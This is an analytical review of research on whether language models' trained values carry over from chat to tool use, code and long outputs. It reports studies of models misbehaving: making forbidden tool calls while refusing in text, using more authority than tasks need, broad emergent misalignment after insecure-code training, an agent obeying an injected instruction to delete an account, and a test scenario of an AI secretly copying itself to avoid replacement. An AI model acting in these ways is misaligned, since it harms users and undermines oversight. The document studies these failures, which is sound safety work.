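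Two features of the design probably inflate the gap. The prompts in the versions with tools told the model which tool to use, so they encouraged action more strongly than the chat prompts did. Gupta and colleagues also did not compare the results with those from repeating the request in chat, where a model that refused a borderline request once might comply the next time.

They then measured a refusal signal inside the models. They computed the average difference between a model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, which gives a direction, and used a new request's position along that direction as the signal. With tools available, the signal was weaker in four of the five models. In all five, when an unsafe run was compared with a safe one, the unsafe run had the weaker signal 76% to 86% of the time. This is roughly what the cue explanation predicts, since the models have the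 signal but the new format activates it less strongly.

But when Gupta and colleagues restored the signal to its chat level, this prevented anywhere from 13% to 90% of the unsafe calls, depending on the model, and mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all. In a separate comparison, a system prompt with safety reminders cut the rate after a chat refusal from 25% to 3% in Gemma, but only from 63% to 39% in Qwen. (The reminders stated safety constraints outright, so some of that improvement may be plain obedience.)

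All five of those models are open and fairly small. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) tested six larger ones, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken. It counted the runs in which a model refused in its text but still made a forbidden tool call. All six models did this. Under a system prompt that stressed safety, it happened in 219 of about 4,500 runs with harmful requests, or around 5%.

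Cartagena and Teixeira judged the refusal on the model's last message, after all the tool calls, so "refusing while doing it anyway" can have a milder explanation than hypocrisy. A model that looked up patient records, saw what they contained and then declined to pass them on would rightly count as a failure, since it shouldn't have opened the records, but this is closer to noticing too late than to saying one thing and doing another. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) also found violations with tools on prompts that models had refused in text alone, in some cases with refusal language alongside the forbidden call.

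Refusal is only one kind of value behaviour. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) tested four widely used models on the same value conflicts, once as multiple-choice questions and once as agentic tasks, and found that the same model showed very different value profiles in the two formats.

There is at least one contrary result. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) reports that, in models that had learned to dislike risk, the trait survived changes in how testers presented the decision. Gemma models learned it much more readily than Qwen models did. In Gemma, it also transferred strongly from money to computing time, and more weakly to lives saved and to another user's money. Risk aversion may transfer more easily because a gamble is recognisable however a tester presents it, whereas a task like ordering a plaque gives a model no sign that honesty is at stake.

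### Bad behaviour that spreads from code to chat

Undesirable behaviour also carries over between formats, sometimes widely. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code and not mention the security flaw. The model then gave dangerous medical advice, lied about facts and praised Nazis in conversations unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

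Here the training format was code and the new format was chat, the reverse of ordinary value training. In later work, Betley, Dubiński and colleagues recount that the rate of misaligned answers rose from 20% to 65% when prompts had features that evoked the coding context. If we treat the code-like prompts as the training format and assume the original model starts near zero in both formats, the transfer ratio from code to chat is 20/65, or about 0.3.

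Dubiński and colleagues then mixed the insecure code with good chat data, as happens when a few bad examples slip into a large training set. With insecure code making up 20% of the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt required answers as Python strings, the rate was 22.3%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% and 31.2%. Both conditions used the same questions, such as how to make a quick buck. GPT-4o's transfer ratio fell below 0.02.

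The toy model of weights explains this quite well. When the training data contains only insecure code, fitting it doesn't require the model to distinguish code from other formats, so part of the bad behaviour attaches to features that code shares with chat. Once good chat examples are added, the easiest way to fit both sets is to tie the bad behaviour to the code format and keep it out of chat. Good chat data can therefore make a model's values *more* dependent on format when training in another format encourages bad behaviour. The same process may have happened on a larger scale in MacDiarmid's models.

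The separate-habits explanation predicts that bad behaviour should grow with similarity to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested this by measuring how far 822 chat prompts lay from the harmful training data in the original model's internal representations, before any harmful training. The nearer a prompt was, the worse the trained model's answer to it, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset. In the original models the correlation was close to zero. (The −0.73 is somewhat generous, since it uses averages over groups of up to 20 prompts and the layer of the network where the pattern was strongest.)

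Changing the format of the training data while keeping its content cut misalignment on the usual questions by 52.5% on average. For example, a piece of bad medical advice became a function that returns the same advice.

Similarity alone doesn't explain how broad the bad behaviour is. When the Python format triggered it, Dubiński and colleagues saw the full range of harmful advice, extreme views and deception, on topics unrelated to code. A change of character might produce that range, but a habit of leaving security holes in programs wouldn't. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found support for this inside GPT-4o. One internal feature, which the paper calls the "toxic persona", was active in all the misaligned models examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.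 The phrase "bad boy persona" also sometimes appeared in the chains of thought of reasoning models that had learned to give bad advice.

Li, Dai and colleagues reject the character account. When they prompted a model to play an evil persona, its evil answers showed no relation to distance, so they argue that fine-tuning can't be a wholesale switch to such a persona. They also compared the internal directions associated with misalignment in different models, using a measure that is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The score was 0.80 for two Qwen models trained on different subjects in conversational form, but 0.46 for two trained on the same medical advice, one as conversation and the other as code.

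Their evidence counts against a complete switch but is compatible with a partial one, in which training produces a broad bad character that shows more strongly the more a prompt resembles the training data. The mixture of policies from the cue explanation has this form, since the character accounts for the breadth and the selector accounts for the dependence on format. This seems to be the best reading of the two sets of results together, though nobody has tested it directly.

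Reasons matter in this direction too. Betley and colleagues also trained models on a control dataset with the same insecure code, in which the user openly asked for it, say for a security class. These models learned to write the same programs but showed almost no misalignment on ordinary questions. The reason for writing the code changed what the examples taught, as the third explanation would predict. However, Dubiński and colleagues found that the protection was incomplete. When they added similar wording about preparing class materials to the questions, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time.

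### Whether ability carries over better than values

*LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (Li, Sovrano et al., 2026) found that when inputs changed in form but kept their meaning, models often retained much of their ability, while their safe behaviour failed far more often.

One argument for expecting such an asymmetry is that a model gets feedback on mistakes of ability but not on mistakes of value. If the museum's model miscalculates how long the mill was open, the figure will clash with other dates in the report, and a capable model may notice and fix it. If the model leaves out a hedge, 1974 is still a valid catalogue entry, the plaque looks fine, and the model gets no sign that anything went wrong. Almost any training task also rewards being more capable, whereas only carefully designed training rewards honesty.

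The argument explains why a faulty value would persist in a new format better than it explains why the value would be faulty there. A simpler explanation is that abilities have had broader training than values, since models practise nearly every format in pretraining, while value training has mostly covered chat. An ability learned only through short chat replies might fade just as much in agentic work. A fair comparison would need to train one ability and one value on the same chats and then test both in other formats. The persona experiment can't provide this comparison because nobody measured how well its models carried out the email tasks, although Maiya and colleagues found little change in most of the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

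The format of a prompt can also keep a model from using an ability it has. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that searches for prompts on which models behave inappropriately. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. It could do the sum, but something in the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user. In an open model whose training data is public, the researchers could often trace such errors to accidental patterns in the data, such as a style of question that nearly always came with one kind of answer.

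The same search also found a failure of care. Gemini 3 was given code with highly personal comments that suggested the writer was in distress, and it only analysed the code. Murray and colleagues say that models commonly become very task-focused when code is involved. Their tool searches for failures, so it doesn't measure how often these happen in ordinary use, but the two cases look like the same fault, affecting an ability in one case and a value in the other.

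Values sometimes transfer well across formats. In emergent misalignment, something value-like spreads from code to chat after narrow training, and Kutasov and colleagues improved conduct on agentic tests by training on chats about other people's dilemmas. But with the training that developers have mostly used, ability has transferred better than values.

### When the model lacks the information it needs

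Some apparent failures of transfer may not be failures of the model's values at all. In *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, Li and Zhao (2026) distinguish harmful content from harmful action. Instructions for making a weapon are harmful whoever asks for them, so a model can in principle learn to recognise the harm from the text. Whether it is harmful to delete a user's account depends on whether the person giving the order had the right to have it deleted. They write this as a condition on an action *a*:

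auth(a) ⊆ A

Here auth(a) is the authority that the action uses, and A is the authority that the user has granted. The model sees the request and the available tools, but often not A. Li and Zhao conclude that training on inputs and outputs cannot teach a model to stay within A. They want a separate program to check each tool call against a written record of what the user has allowed.

Even leading models without special defence training tend to use more authority than a task needs. On one set of tests, models kept to the least authority required in fewer than 15% of requests. This is partly because a tool limited to one folder requires the model to name the folder, while a tool that covers the whole account may require no input. A score that records only whether the model refused or complied would miss this overuse, because the task succeeds either way.

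The museum plaque example has some of this problem. The museum asked the model to order a plaque but never said whether it could settle a doubtful date itself. If a tester marks the sent email as dishonest, the instructions may be partly at fault. A low score in such a case is weak evidence about transfer.

Still, Li and Zhao's conclusion is too strong. When the input doesn't show what the user has allowed, a model can often detect the gap and check with the user or choose the narrower tool. Developers can also write the limits into the prompt. Li and Zhao's opening example shows that the input may already contain enough to act well. An instruction hidden in retrieved text told an agent to delete a user's account as part of a supposed quality check. The original model refused, but a version with extra training against such attacks went ahead, as it did in 78% of similar cases. Both versions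 had the same information, so missing information can't explain the difference.

It can't fully explain Gupta and colleagues' results either. In chat, their models had no more information about the user's permissions than with tools, but still refused those requests.

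## How value behaviour changes with the length of the output

Changing the format of an output usually changes its length too. The museum's catalogue field takes four digits, its email takes a paragraph, and its report on local industry is perhaps 10,000 words. Thorndike and Woodworth's subjects became much better at judging short lines but did not improve at judging long ones, so a change of length alone might stop a value from carrying over.

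Training presses on a value very unevenly along this scale. Demonstration training minimises a sum with one term for each token:

loss = −Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)

Here *x* is the prompt, yₜ is token *t* of the example response, and P is the probability the model assigns to that token. A single-letter answer contributes one term, a chat reply a few hundred, and a twenty-page report more than 10,000. Value training that consists mostly of chat replies therefore covers the first few hundred positions well, but it seldom covers single-letter answers and almost never covers positions thousands of tokens into a long report.

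### Answers of a single letter

Researchers often measure values with multiple-choice questions because the answers are easy to score. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, checked how well such answers match longer ones. They used a political test of 62 statements with four levels of agreement or disagreement and no neutral option. When the prompt listed the options but didn't require the model to pick one, all ten models often failed to choose. In a sample of 100 of these replies, the model stressed that it couldn't express an opinion in 95 and argued both sides in 63.

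Röttger and colleagues then made GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B take a side, either by choosing an option or by writing something like a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed when it chose an option and mostly disagreed when it wrote freely. Mistral did the same on 23. No statement flipped from disagreement to agreement. A general lean towards "agree" in multiple choice, or towards "disagree" in opinion pieces, would produce this one-way pattern, so it is doubtful that the models held different opinions in the two formats. Small changes to the question, such as asking for the model's "view" instead of its "thoughts", also produced contradictory multiple-choice answers on 23 statements for GPT-3.5 and 14 for Mistral.

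Allowing neutral answers can greatly change how closely a model's stated values match its choices. In *Mind the Gap* (unrelated to Cartagena and Teixeira's paper of nearly the same name), Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) tested 24 models. They ranked 16 values for each model twice, once from direct comparisons between values and once from its choices in 3,000 dilemmas. When both formats forced a choice, the two rankings for Llama 3.1 405B correlated at about 0.2. Letting the model answer "depends" or "equal" in the direct comparisons raised this to about 0.7, apparently because it removed weak preferences. But when the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models because they made few definite choices.

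When *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) added two alternatives to two-way dilemmas, some commercial models chose a compromise about half the time or more. The forced choice had hidden the answer these models preferred, and a data field that can't be left empty would do the same.

Even when the length stays the same, stated values predict choices poorly. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models a standard values questionnaire and then four-option questions about 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values the models endorsed and the values behind their choices was 0.32. For 47 people it was 0.41, so much of this gap may not come from how developers train models. Models also tend to shift in the same direction when the questions become concrete. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value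 Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared a questionnaire with concrete conflicts and found that an average of 7.8 out of ten models moved in the same direction on each value, compared with about 6.2 expected from coin flips. A study that compares an abstract multiple-choice question with a long, concrete task will therefore pick up this shift as well as any effect of length.

### The argument against questionnaires

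Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that short answers about hypothetical situations are poor evidence of what an agent will do. An agent is a language model inside a scaffold, which is software that feeds the model information and turns its output into actions. The short answers would be informative only if behaviour stayed the same across large differences in input, possible actions, feedback from the environment and internal processing.

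Their main example concerns an AI that works inside a company. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and then has to say whether it would. In the agent version, the model receives lunch plans, a fire-safety policy and a cheerful email about a software update. It has to work out that the update will replace it, and nobody suggests that it could copy itself.

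Questionnaires that ask a model how it would behave also depend on its ability to predict its own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this ability in twelve models on nine evaluations, including lying under pressure and giving in to a user's mistaken objections. Each model predicted how often it would misbehave in different conditions. The correlation between predicted and measured behaviour was 0.04, rising to 0.24 when the model was shown the exact test questions. Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" predicted the model's behaviour just as well, with a correlation of 0.28. The predictions seem to reflect some general information about AI assistants but very little about the individual model. The models also predicted lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for a generic agent.

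Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young extend the argument to training. Most alignment methods reward one short text over another, so they also depend on behaviour carrying over from short replies to agentic tasks. Training the model inside one scaffold may not solve the problem, because customers will use it in others.

The argument is stronger against questionnaires than against training. Some of its evidence concerns ability. A scaffold raised one model's success at a number puzzle from about 7% to 74%, which shows that scaffolds affect performance but not that they change values. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call the evidence about conduct preliminary. It includes the gap between chat and agentic tests in MacDiarmid's models. Kutasov and colleagues, however, improved conduct on agentic tests by training on chats without tools. Short training examples can evidently affect long tasks, so the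 problem may be their content more than their length.

### The first few tokens of a reply

Chat replies are where value training presses hardest, but even there it may change only a small part of the text. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared safety-trained versions of Llama 2 and Gemma with the untuned models. At each position in a text, they gave both versions the same prompt and the same preceding tokens, then measured how far the predictions for the next token differed. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

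D(k) = Σᵥ Pₖ(v) × log [Pₖ(v) ÷ Qₖ(v)]

Pₖ(v) is the probability that the tuned model gives to token *v* at position *k*, and Qₖ(v) is the untuned model's probability. The sum runs over every possible token. If the two models agree exactly, D is zero. In an invented example with only two possible tokens, the tuned model gives one of them a probability of 96% and the untuned model gives it 10%, so D is about 2.05 (using natural logarithms). If the probabilities are instead 50% and 52%, D is about 0.0008.

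Qi and colleagues compared the token predictions of tuned and untuned models along harmful answers to 330 harmful requests. The predictions diverged much more at the first few tokens than later on, so safety training had mostly changed how a reply begins. This can be enough to make a model look safe. The tuned Llama began its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96% of the requests. The untuned Llama had already learned from pretraining how a refusal continues, so when the researchers started its replies with "I apologize, but I cannot", its share of harmful answers fell from 69% to 2%.

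The training methods explain why the change stops so early. People who write example replies don't begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through. In RLHF, a model that always opens with a refusal gets no practice at recovering from a bad opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a mathematical account, in which later tokens give training very little to change once the opening has made the rest of a reply predictable. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) claims more broadly that the standard training methods all give later positions a weaker signal.

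This doesn't imply that honesty is equally shallow. A refusal is one decision, and a model can make it in the first three words. How the model will treat a doubtful date on page fourteen of the museum's report can't be predicted from the opening, because that is a separate decision. Training probably goes as deep as its examples require, which is not very deep when the examples are short refusals.

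Some later models trained by other methods don't show this pattern. *SAVeR²* (2026) trains models to reason about safety, and on safety prompts the trained models' divergence from the originals stays high through the reasoning and the final answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), the model assesses a request before it decides whether to answer. Its difference from a version without the safety training was spread over the assessment, peaked near the decision and then faded. Both papers measure their own methods, so they show that deeper changes are possible but not that they are common.

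Reasoning can also introduce a weak point. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal states whether it would refuse. In several partly safety-trained reasoning models, the signs of refusal dropped sharply at the very end of the reasoning. If honesty behaved the same way, a model could note in its reasoning that 1974 is doubtful and still give the year without a caveat in its answer.

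In a long document, though, divergence should be high only in some places. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) examined models after RL on reasoning problems and found almost no change at more than 83% of token positions with one method and more than 98% with another. That training targeted ability rather than values, but an honest report and a careless one should also share most of their words. They should differ around the doubtful dates, which come at different positions in every report. Averaging by position would blur those differences, so it would be better to align the texts by decision.

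### Factual care in longer texts

Researchers have measured accuracy in long texts more carefully than honesty. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words. They split each biography into single facts and checked them against Wikipedia and Google. The share of supported facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500.

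The decline was probably less steady than those averages suggest. If a longer biography contains the same opening facts as a short one, at the same density, then words 101 to 200 were about 89.9% accurate and words 201 to 500 about 89.4%. Under that assumption, nearly all of the drop came between the first hundred words and the second, and accuracy barely changed after that.

Zhao and colleagues tested several possible causes. To see whether the amount of preceding text mattered, they had the model write a 200-word section on each person's career after an early-life section of varying length. Accuracy was nearly the same after the shortest early-life sections (92.5%) as after those of about 400 words (92.3%). To see whether errors spread, they put false details into the first sentence of the biography and let the model continue. The rest was 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original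 sentence.

The number of topics did affect accuracy. When the model wrote 400 words on one part of a person's life, such as early life or career, accuracy was 86.0%, compared with 88.3% when it split the 400 words between the two. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then has to fill the remaining space with less certain ones.

This result concerns truth, which is slightly different from honesty. A model that has run out of reliable facts can stay honest by hedging or by writing less than the user asked for. The accuracy score records whether a fact is supported, not how confidently the model stated it, so it measures the pressure on honesty better than honesty itself. The study also covers only one model, which newer models have since surpassed, and its longest texts are about a twentieth as long as the museum's report.

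### The arithmetic of many choices

A long output can contain more lapses simply because it offers more chances for them. If a model acts on the value with probability *p* at each of *n* independent choices, the chance that the whole output has no lapse is *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.99 and *n* = 100, this is about 37%.

| Reliability at each choice | 1 choice | 10 choices | 100 choices | 200 choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
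| 99% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 13% |
| 99.9% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% |

Counting whole outputs can make transfer look worse than it is, because a longer output gives the model more chances to fail even if it is equally reliable at each choice. Suppose value training raises honesty at each choice from 20% to 99% in every format. The share of fully honest outputs rises by 79 points for chat replies with one choice, but by only 37 points for reports with 100 choices. The transfer ratio, which is the gain in reports divided by the gain in chat, is then 0.47, although the training carried over completely.

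Real choices aren't independent. A model that leaves a needed hedge off one date may be more likely to leave it off the next. Suppose a report involves 100 choices, and the chance of a lapse is 1% after a good choice but 50% after a lapse. The share of reports with no lapses is still 37%, because it depends only on avoiding the first lapse, but the average number of lapses per report almost doubles, from 1.0 to 1.9. If a tester has instead measured 1% as the average lapse rate over all choices, the same clustering means that about 60% of reports have no lapses and the rest have more lapses each.

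Self-correction, by contrast, makes clean reports more likely. If the model rereads its report and repairs half of its lapses, the remaining rate is 0.5% per choice and about 61% of reports end up clean. The model can do this with a draft but not with an email it has already sent. A model might also make a single decision at the start, such as to mark every doubtful date with "about". All 100 choices then depend on that decision, and 99% of reports could be clean.

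The evidence is mixed on whether one lapse makes another more likely. In the biographies by GPT-4o, an unsupported fact made another one immediately afterwards only slightly more likely (a correlation of about 0.1) and had no clear effect on later ones. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite work on longer interactions in which mistakes became more frequent once earlier responses contained errors. The tasks may explain the difference, since a wrong birth date has little bearing on the next sentence of a biography, while a wrong step in a program can spoil every step that builds on it. Neither result is about values, and a model that has misled someone once might continue for a different reason, such as to stay consistent.

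To find a real decline, a tester needs the lapse rate at each choice *k*, which is the number of lapses at that choice divided by the number of outputs that reach it. The share of clean outputs isn't enough, because a lapse rate that climbs steadily from 1% to 3% over 100 choices leaves about 13% of outputs clean, the same share as a constant 1% over 200 choices. The choices also have to be equally hard. If the museum's report puts famous dates first and obscure ones last, honesty may fall towards the end because the later dates are harder, whatever the report's length.

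### Long conversations and agentic tasks

Several studies have looked for a gradual loss of character over long conversations, usually called persona drift. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which Llama 2 70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. According to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), one suggested cause is that the model attends less to its opening instructions as the conversation grows. That would weaken a role assigned in the prompt, but values trained into the weights don't fade in the same way, so these results may overstate the danger to them.

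The subject of the conversation also matters. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked an internal signal of the assistant persona in three open models. The signal weakened most often in conversations about therapy and philosophy, and generally stayed stable in conversations about coding.

Results differed in agentic coding. For *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 57 real sessions between people and coding agents, some thousands of steps long. They copied a session at various points and asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. They also asked the same question after meaningless filler text of the same length. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 3 for how closely it kept to the usual assistant manner. One model chose Python after the real session, but after the filler it said it had no preferences.

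In tests on one long session, 17 of 23 models had average scores at least 0.30 points lower after the real session than after filler of the same length. Length alone therefore can't explain the difference. In the wider set of sessions, the drift was already present a tenth of the way through and then declined slightly. This may explain why coding looked stable in *The Assistant Axis*, since a change that happens early and then holds would show little trend from turn to turn.

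The size of the effect is uncertain. For Claude Sonnet 5, the model that Ding and colleagues tested on all 57 sessions, the average gap was 0.165 points according to the main judge. However, five different judges disagreed even on the gap's direction. Among newer models, Claude Opus 5 showed a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 showed almost none.

As with most of the ten trained personas, the trait that drifts here is a way of speaking rather than a value. A short reminder restored the usual way of speaking in nearly all the models, but it explicitly stated that they had no aesthetic preferences, so they may just have been following that instruction.

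Agentic tasks press a model to finish the job, and that pressure may matter more than the number of steps. In the agentic tasks of *Agent-ValueBench*, where the conflict between values shows only as the agent works, conscientiousness was among the top three personality traits for 12 of 14 models, while honesty-humility, which covers modesty as well as sincerity, was in the bottom two for 13. The benchmark forces traits to compete, so a low rank doesn't mean a model is dishonest. But the ranking is what one would expect if models put completing the museum's order ahead of raising a doubt about the date.

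### One score for a long output

RL can in principle train a value at any length, because the model writes the long outputs itself. However, a single score at the end doesn't show which passage earned it. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) gives an approximate formula for the credit that each token receives:

Aₜ ≈ γᵀ⁻ᵗ × R

R is the score for the whole output, T is the position of the last token, and γ is a discount factor. Because γ is close to 1, nearly every token gets credit of the same sign. Training then makes each token more or less probable in proportion to its credit. If the museum's report scores well overall, training reinforces both the careful hedges on page three and the unhedged 1974 on page fourteen.

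Over many reports, training should still favour useful hedges, but the signal is weak. Suppose a report contains 200 dates, the model handles each one honestly 90% of the time, and the score is the percentage handled honestly. Hedging the mill's date correctly raises the score by half a point, while chance variation in the other 199 dates typically moves it by about two points. In a chat reply about the mill alone, the same hedge would determine the whole score.

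With a real scorer, the date may not affect the score at all. *S2T-RLHF* warns that a few tokens or patterns that strongly affect the score can dominate training. In a long report, these might be the summary and a cautious-sounding introduction, and a model could learn to polish both without learning to handle individual dates any better.

The formula assumes that training has only a poor running estimate of the final score. With a good estimate, a passage gets credit for how much it raises or lowers the expected score, which singles out the bare date more clearly. But this works only if the final score depends on the date, and a score for completing the plaque order wouldn't.

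## Whether varying the format of the training data helps

If chat training leaves a value weak in other formats, the obvious remedy is to train in those formats too. Coaches and teachers face a similar choice between drilling one version of a task and mixing several. In experiments, people who practice a mix often transfer what they learned better, although they perform worse during practice.

### Varied practice in people

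Kerr and Booth (1978), in *Specific and varied practice of motor skill*, measured 64 children at the start and end of a 12-week physical education programme. Among the 8-year-olds, one group practised a throwing task at 3 feet and the other at 2 and 4 feet. Both groups then took a test at 3 feet, and the second group did better despite never having practised at that distance. The 12-year-olds showed the same pattern with every distance a foot longer.

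According to identical elements theory, the children who practised at the test distance should have done better. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, suggest that throwing from two distances taught the children how to adjust a throw, which helped more than practising at the exact distance. They also describe a timing task by Catalano and Kleiner, in which people pressed a button when a moving object reached a certain point. During practice, people who trained at one speed were off by 38 milliseconds on average, and people who trained at four speeds were off by 52. But at new speeds outside the practised range, the people who had trained at four speeds were more accurate.

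Learning words is a closer comparison to learning values. Nitsch taught people invented words such as *crinch*, which meant to offend someone. Some people saw only examples set in a restaurant, while others saw examples from many settings. The group with varied examples was better at recognising new kinds of example, although the restaurant group was better at identifying the concept in a restaurant.

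The benefit is less reliable than these results suggest. In 2018 Willey and Liu gave adults 20 sessions of beanbag throwing, either at 7 feet or at a mix of 5 and 9 feet. The varied group had no advantage at 7 feet, though it did better at distances that were new to both groups. For short-term learning, *Limited generalization with varied, as compared to specific, practice* (2018) reports the result described in its title.

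In 1968 Posner and Keele found that people who learned dot patterns from heavily distorted examples were better at classifying new distorted ones. But everyone trained until they reached a set standard, so the people who saw these more varied examples tended to get more training. In 2024 Hu and Nosofsky gave two groups the same number of trials, and the group with less varied examples did better on the new patterns. They also used random patterns instead of recognisable shapes, which may explain part of the reversal. A comparison of training sets for a language model should therefore hold the total amount of training fixed.

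### Four kinds of variety

Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022), in *How variability shapes learning and generalization*, reviewed work from many fields and concluded that variability tends to make early learning harder and later performance more general. *The role of variability* (2022), the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' summary of the review, adds that researchers have used "variability" to mean at least four things and have never compared them directly. In a training set, these four are more examples, examples that differ more from each other, more contexts, and the same examples in a more mixed order.

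In *Stimulus variation-based training enhances artificial grammar learning*, Schiff separated the effect of new examples from the effect of repetition. In the study, 147 students learned an invented grammar. Some saw the same 15 strings of letters one, two or three times, and others saw 15, 30 or 45 different strings. Varied training improved learning.

A value data set can also include more varied examples, such as doubtful drug doses and quotations as well as dates. There may be a limit to how much this helps. *Applying different levels of practice variability for motor learning* compared several amounts of practice variety in novices learning a throw and found that more variety was not better.

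A change of context keeps the lesson and alters the situation around it, as Nitsch did with *crinch*. A change of output format is mostly a change of this kind, but it can also change the right response. In *Stimulus variability improves generalization following response inhibition training*, 96 adults practised holding back a button press for either one stimulus or six, and practice on six carried over better to new stimuli. This experiment is relevant because the museum's model has to hold back in a similar way when it leaves a field empty or delays an email.

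Order is the best measured of the four. *The effect of contextual interference on transfer in motor learning* (Czyż, Wójcik and Solarská, 2024) pooled 34 studies and found that practising tasks in random order, instead of finishing one before starting the next, improved transfer by 0.55 standard deviations. Order may also explain some failures of varied practice. According to *Influence of Practice Schedule on Testing Schema Theory Predictions in Adults*, studies of adults have consistently supported varied practice only when its order was random. Developers can get this benefit with little effort by shuffling the examples within a training stage, though mixing them across stages is a separate decision.

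### Harmlessness tasks with unused tools

Kutasov and colleagues directly tested a change of context in their tool-definition experiment. They ran RL on an early, lightly trained version of Claude Sonnet 4, using several mixtures of harmlessness tasks. The original tasks covered many topics but shared one format, in which a user made a harmful request or tried to trick the model into helping, with a short system prompt or none.

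The researchers then made a second version of these tasks, which kept the user's messages the same but added definitions of tools the model could call and longer, more varied system prompts. Some of these prompts described a situation in which helping with the harmful request was supposedly acceptable. A human still talked to the model in every task, and the tools were never useful.

The model was tested on the honeypots, where it acts alone and nobody asks it to do harm. In their introduction, Kutasov and colleagues say the altered tasks reduced misconduct substantially, though in their results section they claim only a small but significant improvement in the rate of progress.

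The three explanations predict different results for this experiment. If training builds narrow habits, the model should learn to write a refusal when a user asks for something harmful, with or without tools in the prompt. That habit would help little in a honeypot, where there is no request to refuse, so the gain should be close to zero. A looser version of this explanation, in which the habit attaches to separate features such as the presence of tools, allows some gain. The cue explanation predicts a gain more directly, because training has made tool definitions a cue for good behaviour. If reasons are what matter, adding tool definitions should not help, although the system prompts might, by teaching the model that an excuse doesn't make a harmful request harmless.

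The result only slightly favours the cue explanation, because the persuasive system prompts could have produced the whole effect by making the tasks harder. A version with tools only and another with prompts only would settle this. Faster progress also doesn't guarantee a better final model, since the slower run might catch up.

Adding tools to the training data helped only a little, which suggests that their absence was not the main reason chat training failed to carry over to agentic work. The difficult-advice chats nearly eliminated misconduct on the same tests even though they were not agentic. Varying the format therefore seems to be a useful addition to good content but a poor substitute for it.

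### The same question in several formats

In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran a better controlled experiment, though on facts instead of values. They took 11,842 multiple-choice questions and rewrote each as a true-or-false statement, a sentence with a blank and an open question. Each format had three wordings, and a model passed a format if it got at least two of the three right. They kept all versions of a question together in either the training set or the test set.

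The main experiments used GLM4-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters. The two middle rows below used the same number of training examples, while the last row used about twice as many.

| Training | Multiple choice | Open question | Correct in all four formats |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Multiple choice only | 53.2% | 26.6% | 12.1% |
| Random 30% of questions in four formats, the rest in multiple choice | 51.6% | 30.7% | 17.0% |
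| All questions in four formats | 52.7% | 34.2% | 19.6% |

Training on multiple choice alone barely transferred to other formats. The transfer ratio was about 0.18 for true-or-false statements, zero for open questions, and −0.39 for sentences with a blank, where accuracy fell. Yet this training produced the best multiple-choice score in the table. Schmidt and Bjork had warned trainers that a method can look best during practice and be worse for everything else.

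When Liu and colleagues rewrote a random 10% of the questions, the share of questions answered correctly in all four formats rose to 16.2%. That increase was 54% of the gain from rewriting every question. Choosing the questions on which the model had been least consistent helped GLM4 somewhat more than choosing at random, but had no clear advantage with Llama 3.1 8B.

However, every format in the tests had also appeared in the varied training, so the experiment shows that a model improves in the formats it was trained on. It did not test whether the model would improve in a fifth format. Gains were small on an outside set of reasoning problems, where accuracy on open questions rose from 23.4% to 24.6% after full training. A larger GLM4 model with no extra training was already more consistent across formats than the fully trained small one, so developers of large models may have less to gain.

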